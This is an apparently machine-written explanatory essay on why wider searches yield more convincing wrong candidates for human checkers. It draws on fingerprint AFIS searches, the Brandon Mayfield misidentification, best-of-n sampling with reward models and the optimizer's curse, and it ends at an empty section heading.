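# Why widening a search produces more convincing wrong answers for human verifiers

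## Search, near misses and human checking

In many searches, a computer ranks a large pool of items by how well they match what someone is looking for, then shows the best one or the best few to a person, who accepts or rejects them. Police forces identify fingerprints from crime scenes this way. Developers of AI systems use a similar method when they have a language model produce many answers to one question and show the user only the highest-ranked one.

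Widening a search raises the chance that the pool contains the right item, but it also adds wrong items. The best wrong item in a large pool usually resembles a right one more closely than the best wrong item in a small pool, so a person who checks it is more likely to accept it. This reasoning rests on several assumptions, some of which have much better evidence than others.

### Two searches that end with a person

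Someone handles a plastic bag and leaves part of a fingerprint on it, which examiners call a latent print. An exemplar is a clear print that police take from a known person. To find out who touched the bag, examiners use an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), which compares the latent print with the exemplars in a database. Each exemplar is a *candidate*, and the number of candidates is the *search breadth*, N. The system gives each candidate a numerical *score* and ranks the candidates by it.

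*Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, by the US Justice Department's inspector general, describes one such search. In March 2004 an FBI examiner marked selected features on a latent print from the Madrid train bombings and searched three databases in IAFIS, the bureau's AFIS at the time, which held the prints of over 47 million people. For each database the system returned up to 20 candidates with their scores. The examiner compared candidates with the latent print on a screen and on printouts, settled on the one ranked fourth of 20 in the file of criminal arrests, and then, following laboratory practice, compared no others on that list. The examiner, not the computer, made the identification, which was wrong and led to the arrest of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer.

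Moses, Higgins and colleagues, in *Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS)*, describe how such a system scores a pair of prints. The program locates the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. It then shifts and rotates one print over the other and counts the minutiae that agree in position and direction within a tolerance. The simplest score is that count divided by the total number of minutiae in the area where the prints overlap. More elaborate versions also weigh print quality and closeness of fit.

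Automated fingerprint identification systems (AFIS) search a database for the prints most similar to a latent print. Thompson, Black and colleagues (2017) stress in *Latent Fingerprint Examination* that these systems were not designed to determine whether any of those prints has the same source as the latent. A high score therefore does not establish that two prints came from the same finger. In a 2010 government test that they cite, with 1,114 latent prints and 100,000 exemplars, the best system ranked the true source first in only 66.7 per cent of searches. *First impressions matter* likens an AFIS to a web search engine, which lists pages for someone else to read. An AFIS likewise produces a list of prints for an examiner to judge.

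In the second case, a user types a question and the system writes n answers. A *reward model* scores each answer, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n sampling. To train the reward model, annotators pick the better of two answers to the same question, and the model is adjusted until its scores predict their choices (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is 73 per cent; if it scores two points higher, the probability is 88 per cent.

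The *verifier* is whoever accepts or rejects a candidate after the search, such as the fingerprint examiner or a user deciding whether to rely on an answer. The examiner sees a ranked list and knows that it came from a search over millions of prints, while the user sees a single answer and may not know that the system discarded others.

A *near miss* is a wrong candidate that closely resembles a right one. Fingerprint examiners call this a "close non-match". *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) gives the term two senses. It can mean a print from another source that agrees with the latent print better than a randomly chosen print would, or a print that could have misled an examiner. Only the first sense is useful here, because defining near misses as misleading would make it trivially true that they mislead people.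 The two senses can also apply to different prints in practice. When Eldridge and colleagues asked examiners which pairs of prints were close non-matches, the examiners reached no consensus.

A *false positive* is a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts as right. The *false acceptance rate* is the number of false positives divided by the number of wrong candidates shown to the verifier. If an examiner looks at 500 wrong exemplars and declares one a match, the examiner has produced one false positive, and the false acceptance rate is 0.2 per cent.

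### More mistakes, or more convincing ones

People who warn about wide searches often conflate two claims, one of which is that a wider search produces more false positives in total. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* makes this point about fingerprint matching, which earned its reputation when police compared a crime-scene print with those of a limited set of suspects. The European Union's new Entry/Exit System was expected to cover 295 million people in 2025. Suppose that a matching program wrongly accepts one person in a million. It will almost never err in a search of a thousand suspects, but it will produce about 295 wrong matches in each search of 295 million people. Judging a match by the program's low error rate, without asking how many people were searched, is a form of the base-rate fallacy. The wider search increases the number of wrong matches without changing how convincing each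 one is.

The other claim is that a wider search makes wrong candidates harder for a person to reject. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* argues that as a database grows, an AFIS is increasingly likely to find prints from other people that are highly similar to the latent, which may raise the examiner's error rate.

A short candidate list separates the claim that a wider search gives examiners more chances to err from the claim that it gives them harder comparisons. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, report that examiners typically compare the top 10 to 20 candidates. An examiner with a list of 20 makes 20 comparisons whether the database holds one million people or a hundred million, so the chances to err don't increase. If false positives still become more frequent when the source is absent, either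 the 20 wrong candidates must have become harder to rule out or the examiner must have become less strict. The same reasoning applies to a user who sees one answer, whether it was chosen from four or four hundred.

The false acceptance rate can rise while the number of false positives falls. Suppose that, over a hundred questions, a narrow search shows the user 50 wrong answers and the user accepts 10 per cent of them, which makes five false positives. A wider search finds more right answers and shows only 20 wrong ones, but these are more convincing and the user accepts 20 per cent of them, which makes four. A higher false acceptance rate therefore does not prove that the wider search did net harm, because that also depends on how often it found the right answer.

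### A threshold or the highest score

How a wider search affects the verifier depends on how the search chooses which candidates to show. One rule is to accept any candidate whose score passes a threshold. If each wrong candidate independently has a probability p of passing, the chance that at least one of N wrong candidates passes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, that chance is 9.5 per cent for a pool of 100,000 and nearly 100 per cent for a pool of 10 million. But if the search stops at the first candidate that passes, a wrong candidate from the larger pool is on average no more convincing than one from the smaller pool, because both had to pass the same threshold.

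The alternative is to take whichever candidate scores highest. This rule always selects a candidate, even when all of them are poor, and adding candidates never lowers the top score. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) states that best-of-n sampling gives a correct output only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) analyses this as a competition between the upper tails of the two groups' score distributions. The average score of the incorrect answers matters much less than their highest score.

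It is hard to combine the rules by refusing to show a winner that scores below some minimum, because an ordinary reward model gives no obvious place to set that minimum. The formula for preferences contains only the difference between two scores, so adding a thousand points to every answer would fit the annotators' choices equally well. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) points out that best-of-n sampling can therefore return the least bad of many unacceptable answers. The paper proposes letting annotators reject every answer on offer and fixing the score of that rejection at zero. A positive score then means that people would, on average, prefer the answer to nothing, to the extent that the model has learned their standard correctly.

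An AFIS search for a latent print uses both rules in turn. The machine selects the prints with the highest scores, and then the examiner applies a threshold that is a trained judgement rather than a number. The argument below is about what happens when the machine gets better at finding similar prints while the examiner's threshold stays the same.

### The argument in numbered steps

1. Wrong candidates vary in how closely they resemble a right one.
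2. The search selects for resemblance, so the more candidates it covers, the closer the best wrong one tends to come.
3. Human judgement responds to some of the same features as the search's score.
4. The verifier's standard of checking stays fixed as the search widens.
5. Therefore the false acceptance rate rises with breadth.

Statistical models and simulations bear on premises 1 and 2. *The relation between sensitivity, similar non-matches and database size* (2014) simulated fingerprint databases of increasing size. Larger databases were more likely to contain the true source, but that probability levelled off while the number of close non-matches kept growing without bound. The ability to tell true matches from close non-matches therefore rose at first and then fell. Such simulations depend on assumptions about how similarity varies among different people's fingerprints, and they include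 no examiner, so they cannot test the remaining premises.

Better matching algorithms and repeated searches, as well as breadth, strengthen the selection in premise 2. FBI Laboratory and Noblis' *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023) lists better algorithms alongside a larger repository as reasons why the top wrong candidates may now be much more similar to the latent print. Gibb and Riemen note that when a search finds nothing, examiners often mark up the same print differently and search again, which gives a new set of wrong candidates a chance to rank highest.

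The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If the score and the verifier's judgment depended on unrelated features, a wrong candidate could win the search without looking more convincing to the verifier than other wrong candidates. Their *shared error* is the degree to which the same features cause errors in both, written as a correlation ρ. In the simplest model, where scores and human impressions both follow bell curves, a wrong candidate that scores three standard deviations above the average wrong candidate will, on average, impress the verifier 3ρ standard deviations more. Searching for a high score therefore doesn't make wrong candidates more convincing when ρ = 0, while the human check adds no independent information if ρ reaches 1.

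The history of both technologies suggests that ρ is well above zero. Moses and colleagues recount that the engineers who began the FBI's automation project in the 1960s first studied how fingerprint technicians worked, then set out to build a system that compared minutiae in a similar way. Some newer algorithms also use texture and sweat pores, which might lower ρ, though experts use such fine detail too. Reward models are meant to match human judgment, so they are trained on human choices. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an annotator had to choose between two answers about who is president of South Africa. The preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa and the other Jacob Zuma, but the preferred one was also longer and included a polite reminder to check recent sources. A model trained on many such choices can learn to reward length and politeness as well as accuracy, and that length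 and politeness may also persuade the next reader.

Experiments on people test premise 3 more directly. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 AFIS lists (55,200 comparisons) as part of their normal casework and varied the position of the matching print. False identifications were more likely at the top of the list, even when the correct match was present further down. The top candidates may have fooled examiners because they looked most similar, which would fit premise 3, or examiners may have trusted the ranking, in which case the score influenced them without any shared features. Either would make the human check less independent of the search. Studies that show examiners known near misses are also relevant to this premise, but unless they also vary the size of the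 search, they provide only part of the evidence the conclusion needs.

Premise 4 has the least evidence. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* reports that researchers have limited information about how forensic examiners set their thresholds in casework. Examiners who know that the database has grown may well demand more agreement before declaring a match, and a laboratory can require them to.

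That possibility matters for the most direct test of the conclusion, which went against it. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 examiners compared latent prints with exemplars from the FBI's current system, which is larger than IAFIS and returns wrong candidates that are much more similar to the latent print. They made false identifications in 0.2 per cent of their responses to pairs from different fingers, and the researchers found no evidence of an increase over the earlier study that used IAFIS. That was only a couple of dozen errors, most of them by one participant, so a modest rise would have been hard to detect. The researchers suggest that precautions at some agencies may be working. If they are right, premise 4 did not hold for these examiners, and the first three premises could all be true without any rise in false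 acceptance.

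## How the best wrong candidate improves with the number searched

According to Premise 2, the best wrong candidate comes closer to a right one as the search widens. How quickly this happens depends on how scores vary among wrong candidates. It is easier to start by counting how many wrong candidates pass a fixed threshold.

### The number of false passes

If each wrong candidate has probability f of passing the threshold, a search through N wrong candidates will produce N × f false passes on average. If f is one in a million, a search of 47 million records, about the size of the FBI's system in 2004, should produce 47 false passes.

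If N wrong candidates are independent and each passes with probability f, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows. In *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, the Cambridge computer scientist John Daugman applies this formula to a program that wrongly accepts one person in a thousand. The chance of a false match is 18 per cent in a database of 200 people, 86 per cent in one of 2,000 and 99.995 per cent in one of 10,000. While N × f is well below one, the chance is close to N × f. To keep the risk similar to that of comparing a single pair, a program that searches N records therefore needs a false-match rate about N times lower.

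Whether the candidates are independent affects the chance of at least one false pass, but not the expected number. Suppose the 47 million records were 470,000 different prints, each stored a hundred times. The search would still produce 47 false passes on average, but they would come in batches of a hundred, and about five searches in eight would produce none.

### The closeness of the best one

A search that returns the highest-scoring candidate has no fixed threshold, so what matters is how high the best wrong score is likely to be. The usual starting assumption is that wrong candidates' scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

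The highest of N such scores should fall near the level t that only one candidate is expected to exceed, so N × P(score > t) = 1. For large t, P(score > t) shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2). Solving N × e^(−t²/2) = 1 gives t = √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm.

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof that the expected highest score cannot exceed this rough answer. For any positive δ, e^(δ × highest score) is at most the sum of e^(δ × score) over all N candidates, and each term of that sum averages e^(δ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by δ shows that the expected highest score is at most (ln N)/δ + δ/2. This bound is tightest at δ = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). The proof does not require the scores to be independent.

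| Wrong candidates searched (N) | √(2 ln N) | Expected highest score | Standard deviation of the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 | 0.30 |
| 1 million | 5.26 | 4.86 | 0.25 |
| 47 million | 5.94 | 5.58 | 0.22 |

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula used for the last column, and its formula for the mean agrees with the third column to within about 0.01. The standard deviation falls as the search grows, so larger searches are more predictable. A search of 100 may find nothing close, while a search of 47 million almost always finds a wrong candidate more than five standard deviations above the average.

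The best score grows slowly because the tail of a normal distribution thins out faster and faster. About one wrong candidate in 740 scores above 3, one in 32,000 above 4, one in 3.5 million above 5 and one in a billion above 6. Raising the best score from 3 to 4 therefore takes roughly 43 times as many candidates, and raising it from 5 to 6 takes about 290 times as many.

The best wrong candidate keeps improving as the search widens, because the normal curve never reaches zero. We can also show this without assuming a normal distribution. If scores are independent and ties are impossible, each of the first N + 1 candidates is equally likely to be the best so far, so the newest one sets a record with probability 1/(N + 1). That chance shrinks as N grows, but the expected number of records grows without limit, roughly as ln N. Going from 1 million candidates to 47 million should bring about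 four new records.

Fingerprint examiners usually see a list of candidates, and wrong prints throughout the list get closer to the searched print as the search widens. Under the same assumptions, the twentieth-best wrong print in a search of 47 million has an expected score of 4.93, slightly higher than that of the best wrong print in a search of 1 million.

Iris recognition is a measured example of this slow growth. The software turns each iris into a code of 2,048 bits and scores a pair by the fraction of bits that differ, so a lower score means a closer match. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their bits. *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes* compared every pair among 632,500 irises enrolled by the United Arab Emirates, about 200 billion pairs. The closest wrong pair differed in about 26 per cent of its bits. In a separate American test with 1.7 billion comparisons,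 the closest wrong pair differed in about 28 per cent. The Emirates test made more than a hundred times as many comparisons, but its closest wrong pair scored only about two percentage points lower.

The same study shows that a search can widen without any new records. The software doesn't know how far a person's head was tilted in the picture, so it compares each pair of codes at seven rotations and keeps the best result. Unrelated eyes then tend to score as more similar, because each pair has seven chances to agree by luck. Any system that tries several alignments of each candidate in effect searches more candidates than its database holds.

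### The person who checks the winner

How convincing the winner looks to the verifier depends on the shared error, ρ. If scores and impressions are jointly normal among wrong candidates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the winner's expected impression is ρ times the expected highest score.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) take the same step in analysing best-of-n sampling, but apply it to an answer's true quality rather than a person's impression of it. In their simplified model, the chosen answer's expected quality is a fixed multiple of its score, so it grows in proportion to the expected maximum score.

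Suppose that the right answer is absent, ρ is 0.5 and the verifier accepts any candidate that makes an impression above 3. A wrong candidate picked at random passes 0.13 per cent of the time. The highest-scoring of 100 wrong candidates has an expected score of 2.51, which gives it an expected impression of about 1.25. Its impression varies around that figure with a standard deviation of about 0.89, partly because the verifier notices things that the score misses and partly because the highest score itself varies. To be accepted, it must make an impression nearly two standard deviations above the expected value, which happens about 2.5 per cent of the time.

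| Wrong candidates searched (N) | False acceptance rate, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random candidate) | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 100 | 0.13% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.13% | 1.8% | 11% |
| 1 million | 0.13% | 3.3% | 26% |
| 47 million | 0.13% | 4.9% | 40% |

These figures are only an illustration. The threshold and the values of ρ are convenient choices, and the results are very sensitive to them. For example, with ρ at 0.75, the rate at 47 million would be about 96 per cent. The right-hand column clearly doesn't describe the 156 examiners tested on searches of the FBI's current system, whose rate was only 0.2 per cent. They may have applied a much stricter standard than the verifier in the example, or noticed differences that the search's score didn't reflect, or both.

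When ρ is 0, the best wrong score climbs to 5.58, but the false acceptance rate stays at 0.13 per cent however wide the search. In the other columns, the largest proportional rise comes early. With ρ at 0.5, widening the search from one candidate to 100 multiplies the rate by nearly 19, compared with about 1.6 for widening it from 1 million to 47 million. If the model is roughly right, choosing among even a few dozen generated answers can make a wrong one noticeably more convincing.

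### The optimizer's curse

Decision theorists know the same effect from choosing among options by their estimated value. The option with the highest estimate turns out, on average, to be worth less than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest estimate favours options whose value happened to be overestimated.

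In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who takes it at face value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the figure would be about 2.04. Similarly, in a search without a right answer, all the candidates are equally wrong, and the winner ranks above the rest only because of error.

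*Decision System Engineering* (2026) treats this curse, best-of-n sampling and the "winner's curse" in auctions as one mechanism, in which the excess equals the size of the errors multiplied by the expected maximum of N draws. In an auction for something worth about the same to everyone, such as an oil field, the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated its value most. According to a review cited in the paper, the winning bids in the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope totaled $900 million, and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. The review also reports that the average winning bid in classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01, and that groups of three or four bidders made part of the profit that theory predicted, while groups of six or seven lost money.

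The bidding results fit the effect of breadth but don't isolate it, since people also bid strategically and may be overconfident. *Decision System Engineering* points out that when evaluators have different biases, selection favours the most biased as well as the luckiest. Similarly, if an answer-selection system's score is biased towards length, the system will tend to find an answer that is both wrong and long when it has more answers to choose from.

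The curse arises because the evaluator doesn't take into account that the option won. A bidder would bid lower if they estimated the field's value on the assumption that six rivals all thought it was worth less. To correct for this, Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods that move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. The equivalent for a human verifier is to ask how good a match to expect from a search this wide if the right answer were absent. Premise 4 assumes that the verifier makes no such adjustment.

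Trained researchers often fail to make it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, looked at 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that used data to choose a policy, such as a rule for assigning refugees to cities. All but two fitted a model to data and relied on a model to estimate how much good the chosen policy would do. They show that this can produce large reported benefits that don't exist, even under the assumptions researchers usually use to defend it. The errors that made a policy look best can carry over into the estimate of its benefits. Such a check has a high ρ, and if the same model with the same errors both chooses the policy and estimates its benefits, the check adds nothing to the selection.

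### Near-duplicates

Real candidates are not independent. Databases hold several records of one person, and a language model asked the same question 100 times may give the same wrong answer in slightly different words. Duplicates add to N without adding new chances of a close match. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random walks that uses the same mathematics, observes that when N is large, the expected maximum is highest if the scores are independent. The figures in the first table are therefore close to an upper limit for normal scores, however the scores depend on one another.

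Only heavy duplication changes the result much. If every print in a pool of 47 million appeared ten times, the pool would behave like one of 4.7 million, and the expected highest score would fall only from 5.58 to 5.16. In the worked example with ρ at 0.5, the false acceptance rate would drop from 40 to about 32 per cent.

Dependence across the whole pool has a larger effect. If all the answers to a question shared some feature that raised or lowered their reward model scores, and every pair of scores therefore had a correlation of 0.5, the expected highest of 47 million scores would be 3.94, about the same as for 15,000 independent candidates. Sampling more answers from one model may therefore widen a search much less than adding the same number of independent candidates would.

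The best wrong candidate can improve much more abruptly than the smooth growth in the table suggests if a wider search reaches a near copy of the right answer. Daugman notes in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* that about 1 per cent of people have an identical twin, and tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that face recognition algorithms failed completely to tell twins apart. A search that expands to include the suspect's twin therefore gains a near-perfect wrong candidate in one step.

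### Heavier tails and bounded scores

The maximum grows slowly because the normal distribution has thin tails. If the probability of exceeding a score t fell off exponentially, as e^(−ct) for some constant c, instead of as e^(−t²/2), the expected maximum would grow in proportion to ln N rather than √(ln N). For a symmetrical distribution of that type with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 would average about 3.2 and the best of 47 million about 12.4, which is more than twice the figure for a normal distribution.

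Which tail applies depends on the score. Iris codes have very thin tails because a wrong pair has to agree by luck on many separate details. Neighbouring bits are correlated, so by Daugman's estimate the 2,048 bits carry only as much information as about 245 independent coin tosses, but a lopsided result is still extremely rare in 245 tosses. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* gives the odds. About one wrong pair in 185 million disagrees on at most 31 per cent of its bits, one in 1.5 billion on at most 30 per cent, and one in 13 billion on at most 29 per cent. A tenfold wider search brings the best wrong iris about one percentage point closer, which a slightly stricter threshold can offset.

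Faces vary less than irises, since everyone's eyes, nose and mouth are in much the same places. Daugman considers one false match in 1,000 comparisons good for face recognition. At that rate, a group of 38 people is more likely than not to contain a pair that the software would wrongly match. A partial, smudged latent fingerprint also has fewer details than a clear print, so results for good iris images don't apply to it.

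Heavy tails in the score don't necessarily make the winner more convincing to a person. The tails may come from features that only the machine responds to, such as odd formatting that a reward model rates very highly. A wider search will then find stranger winners, which a person might easily reject. The simple model doesn't capture this because it uses the same ρ for ordinary and extreme candidates.

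Experiments by Yu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such correlations stay constant. If score and true quality are jointly normal and positively correlated, the winner's true quality can only go up as N grows. But on a set of school-level maths problems, the accuracy of answers chosen by their reward model peaked at 79.3 per cent and then fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers per problem. The score tracked quality among typical answers but not among the unusual ones that a wide search finds. The correlation between a score and people's impressions could also change at the extremes, in either direction, so a value of ρ estimated from typical candidates may not hold for the winners of large searches.

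Many scores also have an upper limit. The simplest fingerprint score, the share of minutiae that agree, cannot exceed 1. Suppose that one wrong candidate in a thousand reaches the limit. A search of 5,000 then has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. Once it has, widening the search can't raise the best score and only adds candidates tied at the top. Unless something other than the score breaks the ties, the candidate that the verifier sees will be no more convincing than before, and the false acceptance rate levels off. However, a limit far outside the range of wrong candidates makes no practical difference. The lowest possible disagreement between two iris codes is 0 per cent of their bits, but the closest wrong pair in 200 billion disagreed on 26 per cent.

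### When the right answer is in the pool

The worked example left out the right answer. If the right answer is in the pool and outscores every near miss, the verifier sees it first, and the quality of the near misses hardly matters. How well this protects the verifier depends on the size of the right answer's lead over the best near miss.

Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper shows how the curse weakens as options become easier to tell apart. They again use three options, but the true values differ by a fixed gap, measured in standard deviations of the estimates. With no gap, the expected disappointment is 0.85 and the chance of picking the best option is one in three. With a gap of 1, the disappointment falls to 0.54 and the chance rises to 73 per cent. With a gap of 3, they are 0.07 and 98 per cent. Because of a simulation error, the original paper reported a disappointment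 of only 0.22 for a gap of 1, and so overstated how quickly the curse weakens.

A right answer that reliably outscores every wrong candidate in a small pool may not do so in a large one. Suppose that the right answer's score averages 5 standard deviations above the average wrong candidate's and itself varies with a standard deviation of 1. Under the normal model, the right answer scores highest about 99 per cent of the time against 100 wrong candidates, 86 per cent against 10,000, 55 per cent against 1 million and 29 per cent against 47 million. These figures are again illustrative, and they assume that the right answer was in the pool from the start, although people usually widen a search because it may not be. They do show that the right answer can be in the pool and still not score highest. Daugman reports that even the best face recognition algorithms in recent tests sometimes made false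 matches when the gallery held the right face and only 100 wrong ones.

Some systems can stop searching before they reach the right answer, even when it would be the strongest match. *Found a good match* (Kuehlkamp and Bowyer, 2018) studies iris searches that end at the first sufficiently good match to save time, and so miss any better match stored further on.

Scoring answers more carefully can improve results more than generating more of them. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compared two methods that used about the same amount of computing power on maths, science and coding problems. One generated 64 answers and scored them with conventional reward models. The other generated only 8 and scored each with a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. The second method did better by 4.3 to 6.6 per cent.

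Simulations in *The relation between sensitivity, similar non-matches and database size* suggest that fingerprint databases have a best size, beyond which adding more prints does more harm than good. That point depends on how quickly new records stop adding likely sources, and a database of people with criminal records may reach it much sooner than its size alone would suggest.

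## The Mayfield misidentification

The Madrid fingerprint that the FBI wrongly attributed to Brandon Mayfield came from another man, Ouhnane Daoud, whom Spanish police identified two months later. Investigators of a wrong identification often lack the true source's prints. Here they had both men's prints, so they could tell which similarities were real and which the examiners had read into the evidence. The fullest account is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

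### From the bag to the arrest

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. The same day, Spanish police found a blue plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations. The bag had many fingerprints on it, but only two were clear enough to identify anyone. The police sent the FBI pictures of 14 latent prints from the investigation, including these two, through Interpol.

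Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's latent print units, marked seven minutiae on one of the prints from the bag and searched for it in IAFIS. *Background for the Office of the Inspector General's Analysis of Fingerprint Issues* explains that the system could search no more than 30 per cent of its main criminal file at once. Examiners therefore narrowed their searches, for example to one finger or one type of ridge pattern. The Madrid print had a fairly rare arch pattern, so Green did not have to limit the search to a particular finger. Narrowing by pattern reduces the number of candidates, but it probably does little to make the best wrong one less convincing, because it removes prints that looked least like the latent print anyway.

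Mayfield's print, the fourth of 20 on the list, was in the criminal file because police had arrested him as a teenager, on a charge that was later dismissed. The Spanish police had Daoud's prints because of an immigration violation, but the FBI's databases probably did not contain them, in which case every candidate Green saw was wrong.

Mayfield ranked fourth among the candidates, which was weak evidence that he was not the source. When an IAFIS search led to an identification, the chosen candidate had the highest score more than 80 per cent of the time and was in the top three more than 90 per cent of the time.

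Green concluded that the print came from Mayfield's left index finger. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract, verified the identification on 19 March, and the unit chief, Michael Wieners, agreed. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office.

On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was "negativo". Two days later the FBI Laboratory told the bureau's counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident" in the match, although it had not found out why the Spanish disagreed. Wieners flew to Madrid on 21 April to explain the identification. According to FBI participants, a Spanish examiner told him that the Spanish had found eight points of similarity but also several differences that concerned them. The Spanish police agreed to look again. According to the Justice Department OIG, the FBI's affidavit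 for Mayfield's arrest nevertheless gave the impression that the Spanish had left the meeting satisfied with the identification.

Reporters then began asking about an American suspect. On 6 May agents arrested Mayfield as a material witness, someone whose testimony a court needs and who might not appear voluntarily. On 19 May a court-appointed expert testified that the print was Mayfield's, and on the same day the Spanish police told the FBI that it was Daoud's. The judge released Mayfield the next day, after two weeks in custody. The FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May but at first said the print could not be used to identify anyone. It concluded only in June that the print came from Daoud's right middle finger.

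### Ten details on two fingers

Green charted 15 minutiae that he believed the latent print and Mayfield's print had in common. Other FBI examiners later used ten of them to identify Daoud. *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, a chapter by the inspector general, compares the three prints point by point. The ten minutiae were in roughly the same places on both men's fingers, pointed in roughly the same directions and had the same numbers of ridges between them. For example, both men have a minutia three ridges up and to the right of the place that matches a distinctive feature near the bottom of the latent print.

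Some distances and ridge curves differed between the two prints, as did the type (ending or split) of many minutiae. Green named the type correctly for only three of the ten. Even so, the inspector general called the agreement extremely unusual. In published examples, prints from different people agreed on at most eight or nine minutiae, and some of those examples used images cropped to leave out the differences. No systematic study established how rare ten would be.

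The inspector general wrote that Mayfield's place on the list reflected "IAFIS performing exactly as intended". Because IAFIS returns the closest prints even when the true source is not in the database, the inspector general concluded that an examiner is far more likely to encounter a misleadingly close print in such a search than when checking a suspect detectives found by other means. The case fits this conclusion, but one search doesn't show how close the best wrong print would have been in a smaller database, so we can't tell from it how much the database's size mattered.

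### How the candidate changed the reading of the print

The other five minutiae that Green charted were blurred or ambiguous marks with no counterpart on Daoud's finger. Two were at the outer edge of the latent print, where a ridge can seem to end only because the print stops there. The inspector general and three consulting examiners found little or nothing in the latent print itself to suggest minutiae in these places, and Green had marked none of them before the search. They concluded that he saw them only after Mayfield's clear print had suggested them. The inspector general called this circular reasoning.

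The seven minutiae that Green marked for the search are the best record of how he read the latent print before he saw Mayfield's. He later changed five of them, and each change made his reading of the latent print agree better with Mayfield's print.

| Minutiae marked for the search | Green's reading before seeing Mayfield's print | His reading afterwards | Daoud's finger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Split | Ending | Split |
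| One | Split | Ending | Ending |
| One | Ending | Split | Ending |
| One | Ending | Ending, one ridge lower | As first marked |
| Two | Ending | Ending | Split |

Four of the five readings that Green changed had been right. His readings matched Daoud's finger on four of the seven minutiae before he saw Mayfield's print and on only one afterwards.

This reinterpretation is a separate mechanism from similarity. How similar two prints are doesn't depend on who looks at them. Reinterpretation happens after the search, when an examiner uses the candidate's print to decide what an unclear mark in the evidence is. The simple model of a verifier with a fixed threshold leaves this out, because in that model the candidate doesn't affect how the verifier reads the evidence. In the Mayfield case, a close candidate changed how the examiner read the evidence, which made the candidate look even closer.

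The mechanisms are connected, though. The inspector general concluded that Green began to reason backwards only after he noticed the real similarities. A wider search can therefore do harm twice, because it can find a closer wrong candidate, and that candidate can then give the examiner a reason to reinterpret the evidence.

Reinterpreting the latent print also undermined a check that was partly independent of the search. IAFIS did not distinguish ridge endings from splits, so agreement on minutia type could not have been why it selected Mayfield. Suppose that the true source's print always agrees with the latent print on the type of a minutia, and that anyone else's agrees half the time. Seven agreements then favour a common source by 2⁷, or 128 to 1, provided the examiner fixed the readings in advance. An examiner who chooses each reading to suit the candidate can get all seven to agree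 with anybody's print, so the agreements are no evidence of a common source.

Real latent prints are less clear-cut than that, and examiners often can't tell an ending from a split in a poor one. An honest second look can correct a mistake, as it did for one of Green's five changes. But Green told investigators that once he began comparing prints, he didn't consider how he had marked the latent print for the search, so he never had to explain why so many of his first readings disagreed with Mayfield's print. FBI rules neither required examiners to record their first reading nor forbade them to revise it.

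The extra minutiae also meant that the identification didn't need a supervisor's approval, which the laboratory required only for identifications based on fewer than 12 minutiae. The examiners had 15 instead of ten. The inspector general doubted that a required review would have changed the outcome, since the supervisor would probably have been Wieners, who reviewed the identification informally and agreed with it. Dusty Clark, one of the consultants, argued that a strict 12-point minimum would have prevented the error because there were never 12 adequate points of agreement. But a minimum would have worked only if the examiners had counted correctly, and the candidate's print had already distorted their count.

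Investigators outside the laboratory reasoned similarly. They found no record that Mayfield had travelled abroad, which should have counted against his having handled a bag in Madrid, but the affidavit for his arrest suggested that he might have travelled under a false name. Officials had drafted a passage about likely false travel documents before they searched his home, when their only evidence for it was the fingerprint identification. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General called the inference unfounded.

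### Pores, ridge edges and differences explained away

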